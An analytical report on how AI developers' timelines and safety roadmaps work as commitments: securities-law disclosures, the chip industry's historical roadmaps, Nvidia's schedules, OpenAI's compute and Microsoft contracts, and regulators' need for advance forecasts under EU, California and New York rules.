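US securities law gives companies some protection when they make forward-looking statements, such as estimates, projections, plans and objectives. Cooley's *Special Note Regarding Forward-Looking Statements*, part of the law firm's guide to listing documents, explains that a company must identify these statements as forward-looking and add meaningful warnings about the important factors that could make the results turn out differently. The aim is to let companies share their expectations with less fear of a lawsuit.

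Congress included a version of this protection in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. An investor who sues a listed company over a failed forecast will generally lose if the company gave such warnings, or if the investor can't prove that whoever made the forecast knew it was false. The Act excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public, though courts can still take specific warnings into account. Investors can sue the company over a material misstatement in its registration statement, the document it files for the offering, without proving intent to deceive, so its lawyers have a strong reason to choose every word carefully.

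OpenAI's "By March of 2028 we may have" begins a forward-looking statement, whereas "We have now reached the goal" would be a claim about the present, and no warning about the future would protect a listed company that made it falsely. "We are making strong progress" towards a 2028 date would combine the two, and a court might have to separate them. OpenAI is not listed, so the 1995 protection does not cover it, but the rules against fraud also apply when a private company sells shares.

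Anthropic became the first frontier developer to list its shares. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, and the shares began trading on November 19, the day after Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 each. The filing includes the prospectus, which describes the company to investors. Of its 335 pages, 93 deal with risks. SpaceX used 38 pages to describe its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

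One of those risks is that Anthropic's models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place. In the roadmap, Anthropic writes that it hopes and expects to meet its safety targets "on time or ahead of schedule". It can consistently expect to succeed and admit that it may fail. But a reader needs both texts, because the roadmap gives the dates without a full account of what could go wrong, and the risk section leaves out how likely Anthropic thinks that is.

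The number of pages of risks in an IPO filing is a poor guide to the danger. The IPO expert Jay Ritter pointed out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list many risks before going public. Lawyers have good reason to include even unlikely risks, since leaving one out could lead to a lawsuit and adding a paragraph takes little work.

On thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's core business plan is to use its AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. The safety roadmap treats much the same development as a reason to have protections ready. Shareholders may therefore hope that automated research arrives early, while the safety staff would benefit from more time.

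Now that Anthropic is listed, investors could also sue over the roadmap if they believed a misleading safety goal had affected the share price. Anthropic's description of the goals as nonbinding would help its defence. Loose wording would also help, because a court would find it harder to call a claim about "a strong majority" of improvements false than a claim about "36 of 40". The law could therefore encourage AI developers to publish vaguer goals, even though it rewards specific warnings.

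OpenAI may soon face the same choice. Constantin reports that Altman told CNBC in September he had no timeline for an IPO, but The Paypers expects one as early as 2027. If OpenAI lists before March 2028, it will have to describe its automated researcher to investors who can sue over the description.

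## Roadmaps shared between firms: chips, data centres and contracts

An investor who stops believing in OpenAI's 2028 date can sell, but a supplier that has built a factory to meet a customer's date may have no other use for the factory. Suppliers therefore want dates they can check against other firms' plans. Semiconductor firms drew up such dates jointly for about 25 years. In AI, the nearest equivalents are the roadmap of one dominant chip supplier, Nvidia, and the dates and milestones that firms write into contracts.

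### The chip industry's joint roadmap

Chip makers identify each generation of their technology by its minimum feature size, the width of the smallest structures on a chip. Smaller features let them fit more transistors in the same area of silicon. Each new generation needs lithography machines that print finer patterns, along with new materials, measuring instruments and design software. Chip makers buy most of these from other firms, which may need years to develop them.

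*International Technology Roadmaps*, by Spencer and Seidel, describes how US companies began to plan these moves together. In 1987 about 20 planners from the firms that were forming SEMATECH, a research consortium, started a series of workshops. In 1991 nearly 100 people met to consider whether the industry could reach 0.12 micrometres (µm) by 2000, about one generation ahead of the forecasts. Many in the industry thought it could but doubted that the extra speed would pay for itself. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) then took over the work. Gordon Moore, the chairman of Intel, led its three-day workshop in Texas in November 1992, where about 200 people from companies, universities and government divided into 11 working groups.

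They produced a schedule for the next 15 years. The table gives four of its measures:

| Year | Feature size (µm) | Bits per memory chip | Area of a logic chip (mm²) | Processing cost per cm² of silicon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.5 | 16 million | 250 | $4.00 |
| 1995 | 0.35 | 64 million | 400 | $3.90 |
| 1998 | 0.25 | 256 million | 600 | $3.80 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 1 billion | 800 | $3.70 |
| 2004 | 0.12 | 4 billion | 1,000 | $3.60 |
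| 2007 | 0.10 | 16 billion | 1,250 | $3.50 |

A maker of lithography machines could see from the 2001 row that its customers would want to print 0.18 µm features, and could work out roughly what they would pay. The roadmap allotted lithography 35 percent of that year's processing cost of $3.70 per square centimetre, or about $1.30. A machine that printed fine enough lines at $3 per square centimetre would have left too little for the other steps.

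The 1992 schedule was less helpful about the size of the silicon wafers on which firms make chips. It gave a diameter of 200 to 400 millimetres for 2001, so a toolmaker that guessed wrong could have built a machine that didn't fit its customers' wafers. The 1994 edition settled on 300 millimetres for the 0.18 and 0.13 µm generations.

The working groups used the overall table to keep their chapters consistent. According to JEITA, a Japanese industry association that helped produce the later international editions, the groups revised the table several times as they found conflicts between their numbers. Unless a row specified otherwise, a generation's year was the year in which shipments passed 10,000 chips, whereas OpenAI's goals for automated research have no comparable test.

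Organisations from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined the roadmap in 1997, and the first international edition followed in 1998, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*. Full revisions came out in odd-numbered years until 2013, and the last edition appeared in 2016. The roadmap did not commit any company to a product. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2012) carried a notice that it was written without regard to commercial considerations about individual products or equipment. Its authors worked for competing firms, which kept their own launch plans private.

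### Marking what nobody knew how to do

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *The National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (1997) describes itself as a roadmap of "technology needs, not solutions". It set out what a generation of chip technology would require and left firms free to choose how to meet those requirements. Its tables marked in red the requirements that the industry had no ideas for meeting, and the coordinating group worried that this edition had much more red than earlier ones.

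The roadmap also explained what kind of work each generation needed in 1997. (One µm is 1,000 nanometres, or nm.)

| Generation | State of the work in 1997 |
|---|---|
| 250 nm | In production |
| 180 nm | Solutions chosen, with large investments needed to make them ready for factories |
| 150 nm | Final choice of lithography under way, for 2001 |
| 130 nm | Researchers testing whether several methods could work, for 2003 |
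| 100 nm and below | New ideas needed, for 2006 and later |

A university researcher could read a red entry as a problem that customers already wanted solved by a certain date. A firm about to invest in a factory could see which parts of its plan depended on something not yet invented. The SIA used the same information to argue for more funding for research beyond 130 nm, where researchers had to divide a small budget among many possible methods.

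Spencer and Seidel report that the US government used the roadmap in setting its research priorities and that SEMATECH organised its programmes around it. The 1992 edition found that the industry was investing too little in design, testing and packaging compared with manufacturing, and SEMATECH's board ordered new work in those areas the next year. Both had a stake in the process, since Spencer ran SEMATECH and Seidel led one of the working groups. But they admit that a roadmap is out of date as soon as it is written, and that theirs cost about $1 million a year.

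### How Intel used roadmaps to decide on investments

The usual methods of capital budgeting compare the cost and expected income of one project at a time. This works badly for a chip factory, which can stand idle because one supplier's machine is late.

Miller and O'Leary (2007), in *Mediating instruments and making markets*, describe how Intel tied its investment decisions to technology roadmaps, so that managers could judge a proposal both by its expected return and by how well it fitted what suppliers and other firms planned to have ready. They call roadmaps and Moore's law "mediating instruments" because they connect engineers' views of what is possible with managers' views of what will be profitable.

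Intel had unusual influence over the industry's roadmap. Moore was its chairman when he led the 1992 workshop, so the company planned around dates it had helped to set. A small materials firm had much less say, and a study of Intel can't show how useful the dates were to such a firm.

### Moore's law as a self-fulfilling expectation

In 1965 Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue. He later revised the doubling period to two years. The 1994 roadmap assumed a fourfold increase every three years for another 15 years, or about a thousandfold in all (4^5 = 1,024). Many experts doubted that the industry could keep this up, but they could not agree on a slower rate, so the organisers kept the assumption.

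A self-fulfilling expectation is a prediction that comes true partly because people act on it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie argued in the 1990s that Moore's law had become one, because engineers and investors used it to decide what to build and fund. Harro van Lente and Arie Rip described the steps in a 1998 essay. Someone first presents a rate of progress as possible. Once enough people accept it, they treat it as a requirement for the industry, with tasks for particular groups, and those who plan for less expect to fall behind.

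The roadmap's sponsors wanted this effect. According to NIST, the US standards agency, chip makers set up the roadmap to find future gaps in manufacturing technology so that chips would keep pace with Moore's law.

A simple example shows how belief can settle a date. Suppose a chip maker and a toolmaker can each get ready for 2001 or for 2004. If both choose 2001, each earns $300 million. A firm that gets ready for 2004 earns $200 million whatever the other does, and one that is ready in 2001 without its partner loses $100 million. If p is the probability that the partner will be ready in 2001, preparing for that year is worthwhile only when

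300p − 100(1 − p) > 200, or p > 0.75.

Both firms will be ready in whichever year they both expect, whether 2001 or 2004. A roadmap can raise p above 0.75 without changing the technology. But it could not have made 1998 a workable date if nobody could have built the machine by then.

### Good forecast or self-fulfilling date?

When a chip generation arrives on the roadmap's date, either the forecast was good or everyone built to the date. Arriving on time can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict it. The best test would be an edition of the roadmap that moved a date for reasons unrelated to the technology, such as a clerical error. If machines and factories then arrived on the new date, the likely cause would be that firms believed the roadmap. The historical comparisons are less exact than this test would be.

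Spencer and Seidel put the industry's productivity growth at 25 to 30 percent a year for nearly three decades before the mid-1990s, so the joint roadmap cannot have started the trend. Moore's prediction could still have been self-fulfilling, since it had been public for most of that time.

The 1992 schedule offers a better comparison because its targets had the same authors and publicity. Chip makers reached the scheduled feature sizes, but logic chips did not reach the target of 1,250 mm² by 2007. Even now, the largest chip that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure is 858 mm², according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026). Smaller features helped to cut the cost of each transistor, so almost every firm had a reason to pursue them. A larger chip costs more and is more likely to contain a defect, so fewer firms wanted one, and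 publishing a target did not make up for the weaker incentive.

Larger wafers are a similar case. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, three of the toolmakers' largest customers, announced that they aimed to begin moving from 300-millimetre to 450-millimetre wafers in 2012. The toolmakers did not think the move was in their interest, because they would have had to pay for much of the development with little prospect of earning the money back. The industry still uses 300-millimetre wafers.

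### Beating the roadmap

In the 1990s, chip makers tried to beat the roadmap's dates. Moving from a 0.25 to a 0.18 µm process roughly halves the area of a given circuit (0.18² ÷ 0.25² ≈ 0.52), so a firm that moved early could fit about twice as many chips on a wafer as rivals still using the old process. That firm needed machines before the published date, and toolmakers had to meet their earliest customers' schedules or lose them. Later editions of the roadmap recorded the faster pace, and chip makers then tried to beat the new dates.

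| Source of the date | 0.25 µm | 0.13 µm | 0.10 µm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 roadmap | 1998 | 2004 (as 0.12) | 2007 |
| 1994 roadmap | 1998 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 1997 roadmap | Already in production | 2003 | 2006 |
| Later international roadmap | | | 2003 |

The National Academies reported that the industry expected to reach 100 nm by 2003. In the second half of the 1990s, leading firms introduced a new generation of chip technology about every two years instead of every three. The 1997 edition of the roadmap had already allowed "short-term adjustments based on current practices" to accommodate this pace.

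The roadmap's dates were repeatedly too late, which fits neither an unbiased forecast nor a schedule that firms merely built to. An unbiased forecast should be too early about as often as it is too late, and firms building to a date should arrive on it. The roadmap probably helped firms prepare for the same generation, while competition pushed them to reach it sooner. A faster cycle also gives toolmakers less time to earn back what they spent on each generation.

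### Why Nvidia publishes a roadmap

Nvidia published regular roadmaps in the 2010s and then largely stopped for several years. It resumed in late 2023, at first in a presentation for investors. The Next Platform, like Huang, says the company resumed because customers need to plan their data centres years ahead.

Unlike the chip industry's roadmap, Nvidia's is a list of one company's products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes the version that Nvidia presented in March 2026:

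| Year | Main processor | Main change for the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Rubin | New processors in the existing type of rack, Oberon |
| 2027 | Rubin Ultra | A new rack, Kyber, that holds 144 processor packages instead of 72 |
| 2028 | Feynman | Optical links that can join up to 1,152 packages across several racks |

Nvidia had extended the roadmap to 2027 in June 2024 and to 2028 in March 2025. In March 2026 it added details but not another year. The roadmap then covered less than three years ahead, about as long as Huang had said customers need to prepare a site. Observer reports that in November 2026 Nvidia announced a version of Rubin for scientific simulations, also dated 2028.

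A buyer can use the rack column to design a building before the processors exist. Kyber needs a different layout from Oberon, so the builder must decide early which one to prepare for. In his March 2026 keynote, Huang said customers who wanted to change nothing could stay with Oberon and still move to newer processors. He also said the Rubin system uses cooling water at 45 °C, which engineers can use to work out how much cooling equipment a site will need.

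Financing has to be arranged on the same schedule. Huang put the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre, without any computers, at about $40 billion over 15 years. At that rate, an empty site costs about $220 million a month. The figure serves Nvidia's interest in getting customers to fill their buildings with its best equipment, but it also explains why those customers want dates. Some buyers can't finance the equipment alone, and Observer reports that they depend on Nvidia's backing.

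Suppliers receive both the roadmap and orders. In the keynote, Huang asked them for much more capacity in copper and optical links, because Feynman will use both. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity grew from $119 billion to $390 billion in the six months to October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). About $203 billion of that falls in the fiscal year that begins in early 2027. In November, Nvidia (2026) also announced agreements to help two suppliers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, expand production of substrates, the boards on which chips sit. A supplier with such an agreement runs less risk in trusting the roadmap than the toolmakers of the 1990s did, but it depends more on one customer.

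### Promised and actual dates

Nvidia has mostly kept its recent dates for processors. The record for racks and side products is weaker.

| Product | Date that Nvidia gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | Late 2024 | Volume shipments began in the quarter that ended in January 2025, after Nvidia changed part of the design to improve manufacturing |
| Blackwell Ultra | Second half of 2025 | Shipped in that period |
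| Rubin | Second half of 2026 | Samples in February 2026, production shipments by October |
| Rubin CPX, for very long inputs | End of 2026 | Missing from the March 2026 roadmap |
| Rubin Ultra | Second half of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Kyber rack | 2027 | SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports a delay to 2028 |

Nvidia announced dates for Blackwell Ultra, Rubin and Rubin Ultra in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* (2025). It repeated the Rubin date when it sent out samples in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia delivers first Vera Rubin AI GPU samples to customers* (2026). The samples let customers test the system and adapt their software, so a firm preparing a data centre site could by then be more confident in the date. Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments.

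Nvidia unveiled Rubin CPX in September 2025 and dropped it from the roadmap six months later, before it was due to launch. A count of missed launch dates would therefore omit it, even though the cancellation would matter to a customer who had planned a system around it.

The dispute over Kyber shows why it matters which part of a system a date covers. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that the Kyber rack had been delayed by more than 12 months because a large circuit board at its centre was hard to manufacture, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*. Nvidia had also prepared a fallback that joined two racks of the current type, but SemiAnalysis said Nvidia cancelled it after cloud companies objected to its awkward layout and the work needed to run it.

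Nvidia replied that its "road map is intact", according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Climbs Over 1%*. Both sides could be right if the Rubin Ultra processor arrives in 2027 and the Kyber rack does not. Suppliers in Taiwan did not expect the problem to alter the chip schedule, according to Tu (2026), in *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that Huang's response a week later covered the current system but not Kyber. In November Nvidia again said the roadmap was on track. An investor may care only whether Rubin Ultra sells in 2027, but a builder whose site can take only Kyber racks also needs to know when the rack will arrive. At Huang's figure, a year's wait for one gigawatt would cost about $2.7 billion.

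If SemiAnalysis is right about the fallback, the roadmap also works as a boundary object between Nvidia and its largest customers. These customers have their own detailed plans, and when Nvidia's design did not fit those plans, they got it changed. Smaller customers probably have to accept the designs on the roadmap.

### OpenAI's compute plans and payments for milestones

OpenAI is among the largest users of Nvidia's systems. In October 2025, along with its dates for automated research, the company presented plans for about 30 gigawatts of computing at a cost of about $1.4 trillion, which Altman later said would be spread over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on computing by 2030. Because the two totals cover different periods, the annual average fell by less than the total did, from $175 billion to about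 $120 billion, counting the second from 2026.

Some parts of these plans are contracts. OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services, according to Microsoft (2025). In early 2026 it added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion deal with Amazon, and Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, according to Index.vn's *openai and microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity*. A power company that reads the headline total therefore needs to know how much of it OpenAI is obliged to buy.

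Some suppliers tie payments to progress. In October 2025, AMD, a rival of Nvidia, announced a deal that gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing. OpenAI receives the first portion when it deploys the first gigawatt of AMD's chips, and more as its purchases rise towards six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach certain levels. The companies planned to start deploying the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026.

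Nvidia had announced a looser arrangement a month before AMD's. In a letter of intent, it planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages, as OpenAI deployed each of ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The companies did not make this a final contract, and in February 2026 Nvidia agreed to put $30 billion into OpenAI's funding round instead.

Paying by milestone protects a supplier from paying in full for a data centre that never opens, but it can also make one delay cause another. Suppose a developer counts on a $10 billion payment for its first gigawatt to help fund the second. If the first site's power connection is six months late, the payment is late too, and work on the second site may have to wait even if its own power is ready. The developer can avoid this by keeping enough cash or credit to cover the gap. A contract also has to define deployment, because delivering the chips,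 switching them on and running them for customers may happen months apart.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft made payments depend on a much less certain event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI created AGI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026).

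The companies revised the contract twice, first in October 2025 and again on April 27, 2026, when Microsoft (2026) published the new terms.

| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Until a panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, whatever the state of the technology, up to a cap |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Until 2032, including after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
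| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first | OpenAI is winding down transfers, apart from what Microsoft needs to sell products |
| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's models through Azure's developer interface | Until AGI | Ended, though products normally launch first on Azure |

The October terms gave OpenAI and Microsoft opposite interests in when a panel of independent experts would verify AGI. OpenAI paid Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, and verification would have ended those payments. If that revenue were $50 billion a year, the payments would be $10 billion a year, and verification at the end of March 2028 instead of the end of 2030 would have saved OpenAI about $27.5 billion. Before October, Microsoft had even more reason to worry, because OpenAI could declare AGI without outside confirmation. The panel reduced that danger,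 but its members would still have had to decide what counts as "most" valuable work while tens of billions of dollars depended on their answer.

Microsoft published the October terms on the day Altman announced the target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Reaching that target would not by itself have met the definition of AGI, since research is only one kind of valuable work. But Microsoft could reasonably have read the date as a warning that its income might end before 2030.

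In April the companies replaced the event with calendar dates. Under the April terms, OpenAI's payments run until 2030, or until they reach the cap, whether or not its automated researcher arrives in 2028. OpenAI also became free to sell through Amazon and other clouds. A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company "gave up exclusivity in return for certainty". Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in July, but the April agreement had already ended Microsoft's exclusivity.

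## Timelines written for regulators

Microsoft dealt with its uncertainty about AGI by rewriting a contract around calendar dates. A regulator can't do this, because it must be ready whenever a dangerous ability arrives. Writing rules, hiring specialists and building tests can take longer than developing the next model, so a regulator has to prepare for systems that don't exist yet. The developers' own employees are best placed to predict when those systems will exist.

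### Months on both sides

Suppose a developer takes 10 months from starting work on a model to releasing it. The regulator has three tasks and does them one after another:

| Regulator's task | Months needed | Finished in month |
|---|---|---|
| Write the rule and consult on it | 9 | 9 |
| Hire testers | 3 | 12 |
| Build the tests and try them out | 6 | 18 |

If the developer and the regulator start work on the same day, the model comes out eight months before the regulator can test it. Hiring testers while the rule is still in draft would cut that gap to five months. Without that overlap, the regulator would have to start eight months before the developer to be ready by the release. Only a forecast would give it enough notice, because even an announcement on the developer's first day of work would come too late.

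Rules for advanced AI can take months to write and longer to take effect. The independent experts who drafted the safety chapter of the European Union's code for advanced AI needed nine months. In the United States, members of Congress have circulated a draft SAFE AI Act, which would place government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls delay the draft's biggest problem, because most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress had passed the draft in early December 2026, those measures would have begun in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but would at first have to use them without most of the new testing system.

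### The EU's required estimates

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers from those models' abilities. One way to comply is to follow the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that regulators will presume that a company following the Code is complying with the Act, which reduces the company's paperwork and legal uncertainty.

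Measure 1.1 of the safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires timelines. Each signatory must write a safety framework that divides risks into tiers. The tiers must be measurable, be based on what models can do, and include at least one that the model has not reached. For each risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached. Because the wording refers to having a model, it also covers models used only internally.

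A company must set tiers for the four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, it may use criteria other than tiers, and then it does not have to give an estimate.

The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. It may draw on surveys, aggregate forecasts and estimates the company produces with other developers. The company also has to justify the estimate and explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

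The assumptions behind a timeline can be as useful to a regulator as the date. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes a section for timeline estimates. In one of its sample tiers, a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. If a company's best model succeeds at that rate on two-hour challenges, it needs two doublings to reach eight hours. If each doubling takes 4 to 8 months, the estimate is 8 to 16 months.

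A regulator that needs 18 months to prepare can see from this range that it is already late. It can also check the assumed pace along the way, whereas an estimate of "about a year" could not be checked until the year was over. If the model manages four-hour challenges after only four months, the faster pace is probably right, and the regulator can move its most urgent tests forward.

Under the Code, these estimates are forecasts, because information about future developments may change. Companies must still keep them up to date and use their best efforts to gather the necessary information.

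The company sends the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, within five business days of approving it. Each update must come with a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The company also sends the office a report on each model, outlining how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how its more advanced models may differ. A company normally has to update this report at least every six months for its most capable models.

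The public may not see any of this. A signatory has to publish only a summary of its framework, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its protections if published. CSET criticises these limits on publication because they reduce outside scrutiny. One argument for some secrecy is that a company may give a franker estimate if its rivals and investors won't read it. But the estimated date could also be useful to others, such as a city planning its defences against cyber attacks.

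The AI Office also needs enough people to use the estimates. The experts who led the drafting warned in July 2025 that the office's staff constantly faced urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following the frontier of AI development. They recommended a foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 people.

### How precise the public forecasts are

Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, while Meta refused. Their public documents can't show whether they have met Measure 1.1, because a full estimate may exist only in the version that the AI Office holds. The forecasts and targets that Anthropic and OpenAI do publish are less precise than the Code requires:

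| Public statement | Date given | What a regulator still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on help with chemical and biological weapons | "In the next few months" | When the months began, and how likely the advance is |
| Anthropic on automating the work of top research teams | "As soon as early 2027" | The most likely date and the latest one |
| OpenAI on an automated AI researcher | March 2028 | The chance of success, and which risk tier the system would reach |

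The statement about weapons is closest to what the Code calls for, because it concerns a specific danger. Anthropic is watching for models that could significantly help expert-backed teams cause far more damage than COVID-19 did, and lists this under potential advances "in the next few months". The description of current models just above it is dated February 22, 2026, but the "next few months" wording was still there in late November. That period has probably ended if it began in February, but if it began with the latest update in October, a regulator should still be preparing.

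Anthropic gave a firmer forecast in its March 2025 recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan. It expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that could match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on their own for days or weeks. The current roadmap describes something slightly different, AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

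The dates are similar, but the 2025 forecast is easier to prove wrong. If no such system exists by mid-2027, what Anthropic told the White House will have been wrong. The roadmap only calls early 2027 "plausible" as the earliest date, so it could still be right if the system arrives several years later. Officials can't tell from the two texts whether Anthropic has become less confident or is describing a different system more cautiously.

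A forecast addressed to a government may also support a request. In the recommendations that included its forecast, Anthropic asked for a national target of 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. The forecast's early date made that request look more urgent. Officials therefore have reason to ask for the assumptions behind the forecast, though the request doesn't make it dishonest.

### California and New York

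Neither California nor New York requires developers to forecast what their models will be able to do. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is mainly about present risks and about incidents that have already happened. Large frontier developers have these duties:

| What the developer must provide | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | The public | At all times, with a review at least once a year |
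| A materially changed framework and a justification | The public | Within 30 days of the change |
| A report on a new model | The public | By the time the model launches |
| A summary of catastrophic risks from using models internally | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| A report of a critical safety incident | The same office | Within 15 days of discovering it |

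If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The summary of internal risks comes closest to advance warning, because a lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it. But the state learns about such a model only once it exists, which is too late for an agency that needs 18 months' notice.

The duty to justify changes makes it harder for a developer to weaken its framework quietly. The law doesn't require good reasons, but it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, and a violation can cost up to $1 million. A developer that redacts a published document must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

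This protection may not extend to Anthropic's roadmap. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company published in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The roadmap is part of the RSP, so moving one of its dates probably would not trigger the 30-day duty. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the compliance framework as weaker than the RSP and lacking binding provisions on internal use.

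New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar model. Large developers must publish how they manage severe risks, and must report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers who break them. The United States has no federal law of this kind. Hashim and colleagues count three serious bills in Congress, none of which would override stronger state laws.

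Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic's draft bill would replace some state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June the company had wanted state rules to stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous, according to Quartz (2026). The two positions are compatible only if the federal duties are as strong as the state rules they replace.

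### OpenAI's proposal for mandatory tracking

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its research intern goal and proposed that AI companies, including itself, be legally required to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* defines recursive self-improvement as AI helping to develop more capable AI, which can then contribute to further advances. OpenAI promised to keep publishing such data even without a law. A member of the OpenAI team behind the data argued that without publication, only a few frontier labs would see these changes, and asked other companies to publish their own data.

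Regular measurements would let regulators adjust their plans without waiting for a company to revise its target date. If the share of long research tasks that agents complete on their own doubled between two reports, officials could bring their preparations forward. But the reports would have to be comparable. OpenAI's definition of "researcher" includes people who build infrastructure and manage projects, so a company that counted only scientists could report a very different figure for the same amount of automation.

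Some measures are also easy to misread. OpenAI's staff ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026, but the company warns that its computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. High-level planning was still a minimal share of what the agents wrote. If a law required only a count of experiments, regulators could therefore conclude that AI was taking over research decisions when people were running more tests on more chips.

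OpenAI's data on its security restrictions show how much a regulator's conclusions can depend on what it tracks. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested it might have critical hacking abilities. During the following week, the computing power for training models of that class fell by 59.2 percent. Other models received 17.2 percent more, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. An official who tracked Astra alone would have concluded that training had slowed sharply, although by these figures total computing power for this kind of training fell by only about 2 percent.

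### The proposal on embedded evaluators

Anthropic's next policy goal is to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026, on who should check such figures. The proposal should cover how to fund evaluators who work inside AI companies, what access they need and how to protect their independence. As of December 5, the goal was still open and Anthropic had not published a proposal.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay dated November by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation. Other principles concern the speed of development. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei wants independent experts to have the same access as employees so they can check on site whether a company follows its safety rules. Anthropic's draft bill would require outside evaluators to register with the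 Department of Commerce and report certain imminent dangers within 72 hours.

Anthropic will decide for itself whether it has met the goal. In July it counted a broader set of policy proposals, written mainly for the US federal government (Anthropic, 2026), as meeting its earlier goal of a "roadmap for policymakers". The new goal is easier for outsiders to grade because it lists three questions to answer, so a paper that omitted funding would fall short even if it came out on time.

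Funding may be the hardest of the three. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models and safeguards, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. It also acknowledged that nobody had settled how to fund independent evaluation or what information evaluators should see. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) notes that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better.

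### Developers who grade their own dates

Critics have objected that Anthropic and OpenAI set their own goals and grade their own results. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

The EU's estimates are open to the same objection, because each company defines its own risk tiers. A company that sets its next tier very high can honestly report that it is years from reaching it. CSET sees some protection in requiring companies to set their criteria in advance, because this stops them from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a launch. But a company can still choose a convenient tier when it sets those criteria.

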